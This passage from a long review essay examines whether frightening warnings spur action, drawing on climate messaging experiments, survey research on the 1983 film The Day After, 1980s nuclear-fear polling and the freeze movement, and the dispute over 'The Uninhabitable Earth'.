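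Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested collective efficacy directly in a much larger study, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*. They randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 climate messages or to a control group, which watched a video about tying knots. One message described how the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, had helped advance climate policies in the Inflation Reduction Act, and said that taking part makes people happier. It increased public advocacy, such as sharing a video or agreeing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points (d = 0.30), and political advocacy, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative, by 6 points (d = 0.16).

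Another message was a fear appeal with a collective remedy. It described rising seas, stronger hurricanes and food shortages, pointed out that the poor would suffer most, and said that collective action and innovation could prevent this. The table compares the two messages with the control group, after adjusting for how long each took. The adjustment makes the first message's effects somewhat smaller than the figures above.

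| Outcome | Past success and good feelings, points (95% interval) | Threat, injustice and a collective remedy, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Public advocacy | +8 (5 to 11) | +4 (1 to 7) |
| Political advocacy | +4 (2 to 6) | +1 (−1 to 3) |
| Donating or moving money | +6 (4 to 9) | +5 (3 to 8) |
| Flying less and eating less beef | +6 (3 to 9) | +1 (−3 to 4) |

The frightening message did not backfire on any of these outcomes. It raised the odds of writing a letter in favour of climate action by 17%, compared with 22% for the hopeful message. The researchers delivered the letters to participants' representatives.

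Goldwert and colleagues attribute the hopeful message's success mainly to stronger efficacy beliefs. In follow-up experiments, efficacy and positive emotion each contributed, and the two together worked better than either alone. The table can't show whether fear weakened the other message, because that message also named no campaign that had won anything. A video arguing that organising matters more than personal carbon footprints also did less well than the hopeful message, which suggests that people may need evidence of success as well as a reason to work together.

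The study has two important weaknesses. In the control group, 39% dropped out before finishing the outcome questions, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw either message. The hopeful message still had an effect under pessimistic assumptions about those who dropped out, but some of the others did not. Only a quarter of participants answered a follow-up two weeks later, too few to tell whether any effect lasted. The hopeful message was also the most effective for Democrats, while most of the messages did little for Republicans.

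Stressing efficacy does not always work best. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) tested 17 approaches, some of which stressed that a person's actions would make a difference, on 7,624 people. The approaches that stressed social relevance did the most to make people share news articles.

The effort an action requires also matters. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, reports an experiment in 63 countries in which no message increased work on an effortful tree-planting task, and several reduced it. It is apparently easier to get people to express support for a cause than to work for it.

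Distress might even strengthen people's belief in a remedy. In the survey-based study *Evidence for Motivated Control*, Hanss, Ogunbode and colleagues (2025) found that people more distressed about climate change also had stronger efficacy beliefs and took more climate action. They propose that distress motivates people to believe they can help, which is the opposite of what the fourth premise implies. But people who feel effective may instead pay more attention to the problem and so become more distressed, and the team calls for experiments to test this.

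### One warning with three endings

Here is an invented warning about nuclear war:

> The United States and Russia keep nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes. A false alarm could start a war, and one warhead could destroy the centre of this city.

One group of readers gets only this. For another group, the warning ends with a personal remedy:

> Keep two weeks of food and water in your basement. Staying inside for the first days after an explosion greatly reduces your exposure to fallout.

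The last group reads about a collective remedy:

> Treaties can reduce this danger. In 1963, after years of public protest about fallout, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. You could write to your senator in support of new arms talks. So far 40,000 people in this state have written.

The collective ending meets all three of Bandura's conditions. It includes the 1963 treaty as evidence that action can work and the 40,000 letters as evidence that others are acting. Researchers would then ask everyone about their worry and their support for an arms treaty, and count how many stored food or wrote a letter. The theories were not designed to predict support for treaties, so the predictions in that column are extrapolations.

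| Theory | Worry | Support for a treaty | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear usually works | Rises with every ending | Rises, most with the collective ending | Rises, mainly for whatever the ending recommends |
| Fear needs a remedy | Rises at first, then readers who see no remedy suppress it | Rises if readers believe treaties work | More food stored or letters written, but only by readers who trust the remedy |
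| Pressure provokes resistance | Depends on the danger described, not the ending | Little resistance, since no ending gives orders | Some readers may resent the request for a letter |
| Mass death numbs people | Stays low whatever the ending | Existing views harden, for or against | Little change |

A fourth group that reads nothing would show whether the warning alone did harm. Witte's model predicts that frightened people who read only the warning would deny and avoid the danger more than people who read nothing. Fiske's account suggests that many who read only the warning would worry briefly and carry on as before.

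The personal ending might also have a drawback that none of the four theories predicts. Readers who learn how to survive fallout may come to see nuclear war as survivable, as the survivalists did, and feel less need for a treaty to prevent it.

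## The Day After: measured effects of a televised nuclear war in 1983

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, to about 100 million people. The film showed the danger at length but said almost nothing about how to prevent it, so the broadcast was close to a national trial of a frightening warning without a remedy. Researchers knew the date in advance, which let them question people before and after.

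### The film and the predictions

The first half of *The Day After* follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman in and around Lawrence, Kansas, while news reports describe a growing crisis in Germany. After the missiles land, many of the survivors die slowly of radiation sickness. Farmers scoff when officials tell them to scrape off the poisoned topsoil and plant again. In a closing caption, the film-makers wrote that a real attack would probably be worse and that they hoped the film would inspire nations and their leaders to prevent one. They did not recommend a treaty or suggest anything that viewers could do.

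ABC described *The Day After* as apolitical, but the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that the network was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar", according to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception. Officials in Reagan's administration had been telling the public that people could survive a nuclear war. One had said that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

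Both sides of the nuclear debate expected a strong reaction. Groups campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties and hoped to gain recruits. The publisher of the conservative magazine National Review predicted "ignorant public hysteria", and the White House communications director thought many viewers would feel hopeless. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, cleared their schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers. ABC and the White House set up telephone hotlines (Powell, 2023, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*). White House staff also prepared talking points to persuade viewers that the film supported Reagan's policy of deterrence.

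The expected panic did not occur. Some viewers were badly upset, but Overpeck found that the hotlines for them received few calls. In a live discussion right after the film, the presenter Ted Koppel asked Secretary of State George Shultz whether American citizens could do anything. Shultz suggested that they support the president's policies.

### How researchers studied the audience

Adams and colleagues ran a national telephone survey on the night of the broadcast (*Before and After "The Day After"*, 1984). They interviewed 510 people before the film and 418 after, asking about defence spending, a nuclear freeze, disarmament, the likelihood and severity of a nuclear war, and whether people felt able to influence matters of war and peace.

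Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed people in households two weeks before the film and the same people again afterwards, including some who had not watched it. They asked about feelings and intentions as well as beliefs because they thought the opinion polls had concentrated too much on government policy.

For *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* (1984), Nelson and Slem gave 370 university students an 18-item questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it. They did not tell the students the study's purpose, and waited until the end to ask who had seen the film.

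Fiske's 1986 review covers dozens of other studies of the film, including one by Feldman and Sigelman and another by Oskamp and colleagues, both published in 1985.

### Beliefs about surviving a nuclear war

The film's clearest effect was on beliefs about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Fiske reports that Feldman and Sigelman found such changes, as did Oskamp and colleagues. After the film, people were considerably more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies, their own chances of survival and the possibility of rebuilding the country. Young and politically inexperienced viewers were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. In Nelson and Slem's study, only the students who had seen the film became more convinced of nuclear war's harmful effects.

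Adams and colleagues, however, found no change in how severe people thought a nuclear war would be. Most Americans already expected utter destruction, so their answers to a general question about severity may have had little room to change. Questions about food and shelter could still have detected a change.

Most researchers also found no change in how likely people thought a nuclear war was, although Schofield and Pavelchak found one. The film showed what a war would do but gave viewers little new reason to expect one. In the terms of fear appeal research, it conveyed severity much better than susceptibility.

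### Worry and attention

Nelson and Slem found that only students who had seen the film became more anxious about nuclear war. In Feldman and Sigelman's study, worry increased most among less educated viewers, and Oskamp and colleagues found that the emotional effects lasted at least two weeks. But Fiske calls the evidence on emotions uneven, since some researchers found no effect on some emotions. Advance publicity may also have caused part of the distress. In an experiment by Baumann and colleagues, expecting the film to be upsetting probably made it more upsetting.

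Schofield and Pavelchak describe the reaction as depressive. People felt more passive about nuclear war, less able to help prevent it and less eager to survive it. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched, which suggests that the publicity and controversy caused some of them.

This looks like a step towards fatalism, but there is little sign of denial or avoidance. In one survey that Fiske cites, people were far less likely after the film to say that they put the threat of nuclear war out of their minds. If the film had triggered the fear control that Witte's model predicts, more people should have said this.

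People also thought about nuclear war more often, which Fiske calls an increase in salience, but this faded within several weeks. It is harder to establish whether nuclear war also came to rank higher among their concerns. For *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 after it. Watching the film made people more likely to name a nuclear issue as their main concern. But when asked to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, viewers gave it no more importance than non-viewers did.

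### Policy attitudes

Adams and colleagues found no change in support for a mutual nuclear freeze or in opposition to unilateral disarmament. Controlling for age, education, sex and party did not markedly change the result. Fiske cites 14 papers that found no effect on nuclear policy preferences, based on interviews held minutes to months after the broadcast. A 1972 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had found the same pattern. Viewers became more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but their policy preferences did not change.

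Nelson and Slem offer a good explanation. Students' attitudes to arms control were related to what they thought the Soviet Union wanted and how much they cared about nuclear superiority, and the film addressed neither. A horrified viewer could conclude that the United States should freeze its arsenal or that it needed a stronger deterrent against Soviet attack. Shultz argued for a stronger deterrent within minutes of the film's end.

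The only statistically significant change in the national survey favoured Reagan. Adams and colleagues asked whether a nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or under the presidential candidate Walter Mondale. The share who declined to name either man rose from 47% before the film to 58% afterwards. *Before and after the day after* (1986), the journal version of the study, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Another possible explanation is that some of those interviewed later in the evening had just heard Shultz.

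Support for the freeze did not fall, so this was not a boomerang effect on policy. But the result was unwelcome to anyone who had hoped the film would turn voters against the president.

### Intentions and action

Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to help prevent a war but were more likely to intend to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightened people withdraw when they doubt they can make a difference.

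Steyaert and colleagues (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, tested their prediction that the film would weaken viewers' intention to stop nuclear war because it offered no clear remedy. They questioned 63 students before and after the film, and 316 others who had not seen it. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons. Those who had not watched became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, perhaps because the publicity made them think about the subject without showing them anything as grim as the film. These results do not support the prediction, and most other studies did not find the same pattern.

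Intentions seldom led to protest. *Before and after the day after* examined calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had mobilised no new antinuclear crusade. People did call antinuclear groups and a toll-free number, but Fiske reports that they mainly wanted information. Overpeck credits the film with somewhat more influence, noting that White House operators needed a day to count the calls and that more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. But activists had planned the vigil around the broadcast, and many who attended may already have been supporters.

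Six months later, high school students in New York and Chicago discussed the film with reporters. One said it had probably helped make nuclear weapons a major issue in deciding how to vote. Another said he and his friends had talked about it for a few days, then grown tired of the subject.

### Views of the film's makers

There is much less evidence about the messenger. ABC's switchboards received about 1,000 calls, mostly in support, but people who telephone a network are not typical viewers. The best illustration in Overpeck's history is a television report on two politically active families. The Levys, who favoured deterrence, called the film propaganda and "psychological warfare", and Helene Levy said people should consider who had produced it. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, welcomed it as a slap in the face for the complacent. Neither family could name a part of the film that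 had supported or undermined their position.

The Levys' response resembles source derogation. But both families had taken part in demonstrations before the broadcast, and some conservatives had attacked the film before they saw it. Someone would have had to survey a sample of the public before and after the broadcast to find out whether the film itself reduced trust in ABC or Meyer.

### What the studies can and cannot show

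The researchers could not randomly assign people to watch *The Day After*. In the first study in the dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch the film, and watching it had no detectable effect. Anyone who compared viewers with non-viewers only afterwards might have wrongly attributed the viewers' greater sense of control to the film.

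Questioning the same people twice reduces this problem, but non-viewers are still a flawed control group because the publicity exposed them to warnings too. The film was on the cover of Newsweek, and Time's *The Nightmare Comes Home* described plans for seminars in more than 100 cities. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of people who worry often rises from 20% to 35% among viewers and from 20% to 30% among non-viewers. If the two groups are otherwise alike, watching the film added 5 points. The whole media event may have added as much as 15, but only if nothing else in the news was making people worry. That was unlikely in November 1983, when American missiles were about to go to West Germany and relations with Moscow were very poor.

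A questionnaire can also affect the people who fill it in. Someone who spends half an hour answering questions about nuclear war may watch a film on the subject more attentively two weeks later, or give the second set of answers with the first in mind. Adams and colleagues avoided this by interviewing different people before and after the broadcast, but this meant they could not see whether individuals had changed their minds in opposite directions. They also finished interviewing on the night of the broadcast, too early to catch opinions that people form by talking to friends over the following weeks.

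The samples were also too small to rule out a slight change in opinion. With 77% of Americans already in favour of a mutual freeze, the difference between samples of 510 and 418 people has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The survey is therefore strong evidence against a mass conversion, but not against a shift of 2 or 3 points, which would be 2 or 3 million of the 100 million viewers. The other studies make even a small shift less likely, since they used different methods and none found a change.

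So the null result is good evidence that a single showing of a vivid picture of nuclear war changed few people's positions on arms control. It is weak evidence about films that argue for a policy, since *The Day After* did not, and it cannot show how a proposal less popular than the freeze would have fared. The result also comes from one country. It may not apply to the British audience of *Threads*, the bleaker film about an attack on Sheffield that the BBC broadcast in 1984, because Britain's nuclear politics were different.

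### Reagan's reaction

Reagan saw the film more than a month before the public did. He called it powerfully done in his diary on 10 October 1983, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, Nearly 100 Million American's Witnessed What a Nuclear War Would Look Like*. He wrote in his memoirs that it had left him "greatly depressed". Some writers consider this effect on Reagan the film's most important.

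Reagan concluded at the time that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. Overpeck says that the film helped convince him that no one could win such a war, and that he sped up research on missile defence when he learned that some military officers thought otherwise. Reagan also went ahead with new missiles in Europe, believing that they would push the Soviet Union back to negotiations. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan reacted much as the public did, becoming more distressed without changing his position on policy.

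The film may also have had a slower effect. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and Mental Floss mentions longstanding speculation that the film played a part. David Craig, whom GBH interviewed for *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), has written a book arguing that the film helped end the Cold War. But four years of other events, including a change of leadership in Moscow, separate the film from the treaty. Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film troubled him, but much weaker evidence that it changed what he did. He also watched it before the broadcast, so his reaction is not evidence of whether frightening the public puts pressure on a government.

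### The film's later reputation

Later writers often credit the film with much larger effects than the surveys found. In *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018), Physicians for Social Responsibility gives it "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons". In the CNN article *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, Lowry writes that it "almost surely" hastened the end of the Cold War.

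*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on tests of messages about AI to argue that warnings of human extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public. Yet it also says that *The Day After* raised an issue's salience and mobilised people, citing Schofield and Pavelchak (1989). That study partly supports this claim. It found that people thought more about nuclear war and had stronger intentions to act, but felt less able to make a difference.

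Trippenbach and colleagues go further in a footnote, saying that the film successfully affected both public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They recognise that this seems to contradict their argument, but reply that nuclear war was less abstract to audiences in 1983, many of whom remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be true, but the change in policy opinion they are trying to explain does not appear in the surveys.

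## Nuclear fear, worry and political action across the 1980s

*The Day After* was a single broadcast in a decade of nuclear warnings. Seventeen months before it aired, on 12 June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York for a protest against the arms race that Powell calls the largest political demonstration in American history. The film changed few opinions about arms control, but years of warnings from doctors, scientists and campaigners may have had more effect.

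### What campaigners and governments told the public

Helen Caldicott, the Australian paediatrician known for her "bombing run" talks, revived Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1978. The group's speakers argued that doctors could do little for the survivors of a nuclear attack, so the only remedy was to prevent one. Caldicott wanted to shock people out of their routines. In 1982 she asked why anyone should "make sure kids clean their teeth and eat healthy food" if those kids were not going to survive. Sandman and Valenti report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that thousands of activists traced their involvement to one of her speeches.

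Governments tried to make nuclear war seem less hopeless. *Protect and Survive*, a booklet the British government put on sale in 1980, told households to build a refuge inside the home, for example by leaning doors against an inner wall, and to store two weeks' food and water. This gave people something they could do, but many readers thought the advice absurd, and peace campaigners answered with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*.

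In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan announced the theory of nuclear winter in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement. He and his colleagues had calculated that dust and smoke from a large nuclear war could block out most sunlight and lower temperatures on land to −25°C, killing crops and livestock. Sagan told readers that neither a home shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would save them. A box headed "SOMETHING YOU CAN DO" suggested writing to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell notes how small this remedy looks beside the danger. In a longer essay, Sagan himself explains denial as a response to a danger about which "there seems nothing we can do" (Sagan, 1983).

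By 1985 some organisers feared that such warnings were doing harm. Sanford Gottlieb of United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War said that courses dwelling on blast and radiation left students feeling more impotent than before. Sandman and Valenti guessed that frightening speeches revived committed activists and roused the apathetic, but made people who were already terrified more numb. They called this a wager because hardly anyone had tested fear appeals on very frightened audiences.

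### What the polls recorded

Pollsters asked about nuclear war in many ways, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports the Gallup figures on world war used below, and Powell collected the others.

| Question to American adults | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which statement describes you best? | "I frequently think and worry" about nuclear war | 18% (autumn 1981), 19% (March 1982) |
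| Same question | Concerned, but try to put it out of mind | 47% (autumn 1981), 49% (March 1982) |
| How much does the possibility of nuclear war worry you? | A lot | 51% (June 1983), 59% (September 1983), 60% (December 1983) |
| Would you want to survive an all-out nuclear war? | No | 53% (March 1982), 63% (November 1985) |
| How likely is a world war in the next ten years? | 50% or more | 52% (end of 1983), 29% (1989) |
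| What is the country's main concern? | Nuclear war or arms control | 18% (December 1983) |

Fewer than one person in five often worried about nuclear war in 1982, yet most people worried "a lot" in 1983. Worry may have grown, but the questions also differed. The earlier question asked how often people thought about nuclear war, while the 1983 question named nuclear war and asked how much it worried them. Even at the height of the publicity, in December 1983, 52% named the economy or jobs as the country's main concern, nearly three times as many as named a nuclear issue.

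The best polling evidence of avoidance is the 47% who said they tried to put nuclear war out of their minds. But the only other choices were to worry frequently or to think a nuclear war unlikely, so the 47% may include people who were concerned but seldom thought about it, without trying to avoid the thought.

The share of people who worried a lot rose by eight points between June and September 1983. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. Between September and December, when Sagan published his theory and ABC showed its film, the share rose by only one point. News of a real confrontation may have frightened people more than descriptions of a possible war. However, 86% were already at least a little worried by September, which left less room for a further rise.

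Most people also believed already that a nuclear war would be terrible, so Caldicott and Sagan were adding detail to an existing belief. Fiske draws on a 1983 review by Kramer, Kalick and Milburn of polls going back to 1945. Since 1946, between 63% and 79% of Americans had believed that any new major war would be nuclear. The share who rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in 1983.

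Polls elsewhere are harder to compare. In Japan in 1983, the Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *Extent of worry* found that 34% of 2,173 people worried "very much" about war, though the question did not mention nuclear weapons. The figure was 17% among people in their twenties and 49% among those in their sixties, who had been young adults in 1945. In the United States, by contrast, Fiske found that college students reported more distress about nuclear war than their parents did.

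Expecting a war may have led people to save less. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compared 20 wealthy countries between 1981 and 1984. A 10% increase in the share of people who considered a world war likely was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the private saving rate. Surveys of individual Americans in 1990 found a similar pattern. If fear of war caused the difference, these people were planning for a shorter future rather than denying the danger or going numb. But countries and people that save little differ in other ways too, and such a large effect from only 20 countries should be interpreted with caution.

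### Children's fears

Many researchers in the 1980s asked children about nuclear war. In *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, Beardslee reviewed their studies and concluded that many children were bewildered and some frightened, and that children often learned of the danger without an adult's help.

Some figures that reached the press came from very poor samples. Powell quotes a Newsweek report that 95% of first-year pupils at a Houston presentation on the history of war doubted they would live to 40. In the same article, 75% of 370 Iowa City pupils polled by a fellow eighth grader said they thought about nuclear war often or always.

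National samples showed less alarm. The University of Michigan's Monitoring the Future project surveyed about 3,000 final-year high school students each year. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics reproduces the results in *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems* (1996). In 1984, 69% worried about nuclear war often or sometimes, while 84% worried about crime. The survey gave students a list of problems, so even these figures don't show how often they thought of nuclear war unprompted.

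*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, used the same surveys to separate two things that other researchers had called nuclear anxiety. Students high in concern often worried about nuclear war, while those high in despair thought annihilation likely and doubted that humanity would survive. Concern and despair were barely correlated. Concerned students were more interested in government and more confident that they could influence it, while despairing students tended to distrust institutions and avoid politics. This counts against the fear that making young people worry more would also make them fatalistic, though a survey cannot show how a particular warning would have affected them.

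### What set activists apart

Fiske described the typical American as someone who seldom thought about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), an article for psychologists, she wrote that people who did act thought about the issue often and believed that political action could make a difference. In her 1986 review, she reported that activists typically thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day. They differed from other people much more in how often they thought about it than in their attitudes or feelings.

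Activists were also more likely to imagine bodies and screaming when they pictured nuclear war. Most people described ruin in general terms and said more about buildings than about people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering. Caldicott's speeches supplied images of suffering, which may have helped recruit people. But activists also spent more time reading and talking about nuclear war, so their activism could have led them to imagine it this way.

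The 1983 study by Tyler and McGraw suggests that people's explanations of the danger influenced what they did about it. Antinuclear activists blamed governments for the risk of war but thought citizens had a duty to prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters, blamed historical forces. Voters can press governments to reduce a danger they cause, but people who blame historical forces may see no way to prevent war and think a shelter is the only sensible precaution. Temperament could also explain part of the difference, because activists generally felt in control of their lives and survivalists did not.

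Activists in some studies reported more anger and less hopelessness than other people. Sandman and Valenti therefore advised campaigners to appeal to anger, love and hope instead of terror. In experiments on reactance, anger is a sign that people are resisting a message. The activists, however, were angry at the governments building the weapons, and their anger may have helped the campaign.

The dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* also used data from an experiment to build a statistical model of what leads people to act. In the model, denial and a sense of power over political events were both directly related to people's intentions. This supports Fiske's emphasis on efficacy and suggests that denial matters for some people, even if it is not the main reason most do nothing.

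### Whether fear produced the freeze movement

The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It was easy to explain and did not require either side to disarm first. In the autumn of 1982, nine of the ten states that held referendums on the freeze voted in favour. About 60% of all the votes were for it, but in California only about 52% were, well below the 77% support that Fiske reports from polls. People who agree with a proposal in a survey may change their minds when opponents campaign against it. The referendums had no legal force over national policy.

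Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, calls the freeze campaign the political expression of the nuclear fear that spread during Reagan's first term. Powell's survey figures fit this account, with expectations of nuclear war peaking in 1982, when about 40% of respondents thought war likely or inevitable. Each yearly figure averages questions with different wordings and time spans, so the exact peak is uncertain, but fear was high while the movement was growing.

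Fear and protest also shared causes. Cockburn and Ridgeway, in *The Freeze Movement versus Reagan*, trace the movement to renewed hostility between the superpowers, and particularly to a Senate committee's 1979 vote against ratifying an arms treaty. In the late 1970s, a demonstration against nuclear power drew 150,000 people to Washington, while nuclear weapons attracted no comparable protest. The weapons could already destroy both countries, so the size of the danger alone did not bring people onto the streets.

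Most of the support for a freeze predated the fear of the 1980s. Fiske reports that it had held firm since 1945 and varied little by age, sex, income or education. The freeze campaign gave people who already agreed with it petitions to sign and marches to join. Sandman and Valenti say that the campaign attracted millions of new activists in 1982 because it offered "credible hope".

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, offering frightened voters a different remedy that required no action from them. Boyer thinks the proposal undercut the campaign for a nuclear freeze. The Senate rejected a freeze resolution that autumn, and by 1985, according to Sandman and Valenti, many of the new activists had moved on to other approaches or given up.

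The share of final-year students who worried about nuclear war was the same in 1986 as in 1984, even though the movement had declined. If worry had been enough to sustain the protests, they should have lasted longer. Fear probably helped recruit people in 1982, since few would march against a danger that did not worry them. But the loss of a believable remedy explains the movement's decline better than a loss of fear does.

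An earlier campaign against nuclear testing had gone better. In the 1950s, scientists warned that fallout from the tests was contaminating milk and building up in babies' teeth. Boyer says these fears, and the organisations that mobilised them, played a crucial role in producing the 1963 test ban treaty. The harm was already happening, it affected people's own children, and governments could end most of it by moving the tests underground.

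### Why worry fell after 1986

The Monitoring the Future surveys asked the same question every year, which makes them the clearest record of the decline. These are the shares of final-year students who worried often or sometimes:

| Year | Nuclear war | Pollution | Crime and violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 69% | 49% | 84% |
| 1986 | 69% | 44% | 79% |
| 1987 | 58% | 45% | 82% |
| 1990 | 45% | 67% | 89% |
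| 1995 | 20% | 64% | 90% |

People seem to have worried less because they thought the danger had shrunk. Gallup found that the share who put the chance of a world war at 50% or more dropped from 52% to 29%. Psychic numbing would have dulled people's feelings about war without making them think it was less likely.

Fatigue is a better explanation for the public's short attention to *The Day After* than for this longer decline. Each survey questioned a new class, and the students of 1990 were about 11 when the film was shown, so they had less time to grow tired of the subject. Journalists may have tired of it and covered it less. Other concerns may also have displaced worry about nuclear war, since concern about pollution rose sharply by 1990. But that worry had already fallen by 11 points between 1986 and 1987, when concern about pollution hardly changed.

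Better relations between the superpowers fit the timing well. Reagan and Gorbachev met in November 1985 and October 1986. They signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, after the class of 1987 had left school, so the first drop came while they were still negotiating it. By March 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan*, Americans thought tensions with Moscow were at their lowest since the Cold War began.

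This evidence doesn't rule out wishful thinking, because both countries still had thousands of warheads. Boyer describes a similar lull after the 1963 treaty, when Vietnam and other crises dominated the news while the arsenals kept growing. In both periods, people seem to have judged the danger by how the superpowers behaved towards each other more than by how many weapons they had.

### Which position the record favours

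The evidence best supports the view that fear needs a believable remedy to produce action. Activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about the danger often and believing they could reduce it, and the movement grew and shrank with confidence in its proposal. Witte's model also predicts that frightened people without a remedy will deny the danger or avoid thinking about it. But most Americans did not deny it, and continued to say that a nuclear war would be terrible and would probably kill them. The evidence of avoidance comes largely from a poll question that gave concerned people few other answers to choose from.

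The low level of activism is weaker evidence against the view that fear usually works than it seems. If 1% of Americans would have become activists anyway, and fear raised the odds by the average amount in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, the share would rise to about 1.7%. In a country with about 170 million adults, that is more than a million extra activists, but an ordinary opinion poll could easily miss the change. The surveys therefore cannot rule out that warnings recruited many people even though the typical citizen stayed inactive.

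Current polls suggest that expecting a nuclear war is not enough to start a movement. In YouGov's *Most Democrats and one-third of Republicans think it's likely the U.S. will get into a nuclear war*, 46% of Americans expect one within ten years, but no protest on the scale of the 1982 rally has followed. Lytle and Karl's *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* found in two surveys of more than 1,500 people that most do not think about the risk, much as Fiske had found in the 1980s.

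## Climate warnings: fear, hope and fatalism in experiments and surveys

Climate researchers have randomly assigned tens of thousands of people to see either a frightening message or an unrelated text, whereas researchers who studied *The Day After* could not choose who watched it. Scientists and journalists still disagree about how frightening a climate warning should be, and their best-known dispute was about a magazine article.

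### The dispute over "The Uninhabitable Earth"

On 9 July 2017 New York magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells described what climate change could do by the end of the century if people did little to cut emissions, including deadly heat, the end of food, unbreathable air and perpetual war. The meteorologist Eric Holthaus called it "pure nightmare fuel" in Grist. The article soon had more than 2.5 million readers, according to Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*, which defended it, and became the most-read piece in the magazine's history.

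The climate scientist Michael Mann, whom Wallace-Wells had interviewed, was among the first to object. In *Fear Won't Save Us* (Mann, 2017), he wrote that the article exaggerated some of the science, such as the threat from frozen methane, and fed "a paralyzing narrative of doom and hopelessness". Three days after the article appeared, Mann, Hassol and Toles (2017) made a broader claim in the Washington Post: "Fear does not motivate, and appealing to it is often counterproductive". They thought fear led people to disengage from the problem, doubt it or dismiss it.

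Wallace-Wells (2017) replied in an annotated edition that complacency was a much bigger problem than fatalism, and that far more people were not scared enough than were too scared. He accepted the label "alarmist" because he thought people should be alarmed. The Harvard Gazette's *Climate made scary* reports that he later told a panel at Harvard there was "real value in scaring people". David Roberts of the news site Vox agreed. In a passage that Elkind quotes, Roberts argued that even if fear works only alongside a sense of agency, not every frightening article has to supply hope as well, because readers can get it elsewhere.

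The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wallace-Wells's claim is about how many people are complacent and how many are fatalistic, which a survey can measure. Mann's is about how a frightening message affects its readers, which takes an experiment to test. Both could be right, since fatalists could be rare even if alarming articles create more of them.

Critics also mixed the effects of fear with the effects of exaggeration. *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* (Science Feedback, 2017) collected reviews from climate scientists, most of whom thought the article went beyond the evidence. Richard Betts of the Met Office called the idea of an uninhabitable Earth on the article's timescale "pure hyperbole". David Archer of the University of Chicago also found errors but thought the overall thrust was fair. Pierre Friedlingstein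 of the University of Exeter worried that an article so easy to prove wrong would make the whole problem look exaggerated. His objection concerns credibility and would not apply to an equally frightening but accurate article.

Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate communication programme, told Science News' *Does doom and gloom convince anyone about climate change?* that readers who think climate change is a hoax would probably go on thinking so, while those who knew little about it might become more concerned. The most worried readers might feel vindicated or might lose hope. The article also mentions a 2015 New Yorker piece about a coming earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, after which many people bought emergency kits, though no such purchase can prevent climate change.

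The argument resumed in 2019, when the young Swedish activist Greta Thunberg told adults, "I want you to panic." A commentary in Undark (2019) credited Thunberg's personal, immediate fear with starting an international protest movement, and predicted that Wallace-Wells would win little new support for action. But Thunberg also gave young people school strikes to join, so the movement's growth is at least as good evidence for the importance of offering a remedy as for the effect of fear.

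### Early studies of fear and hope

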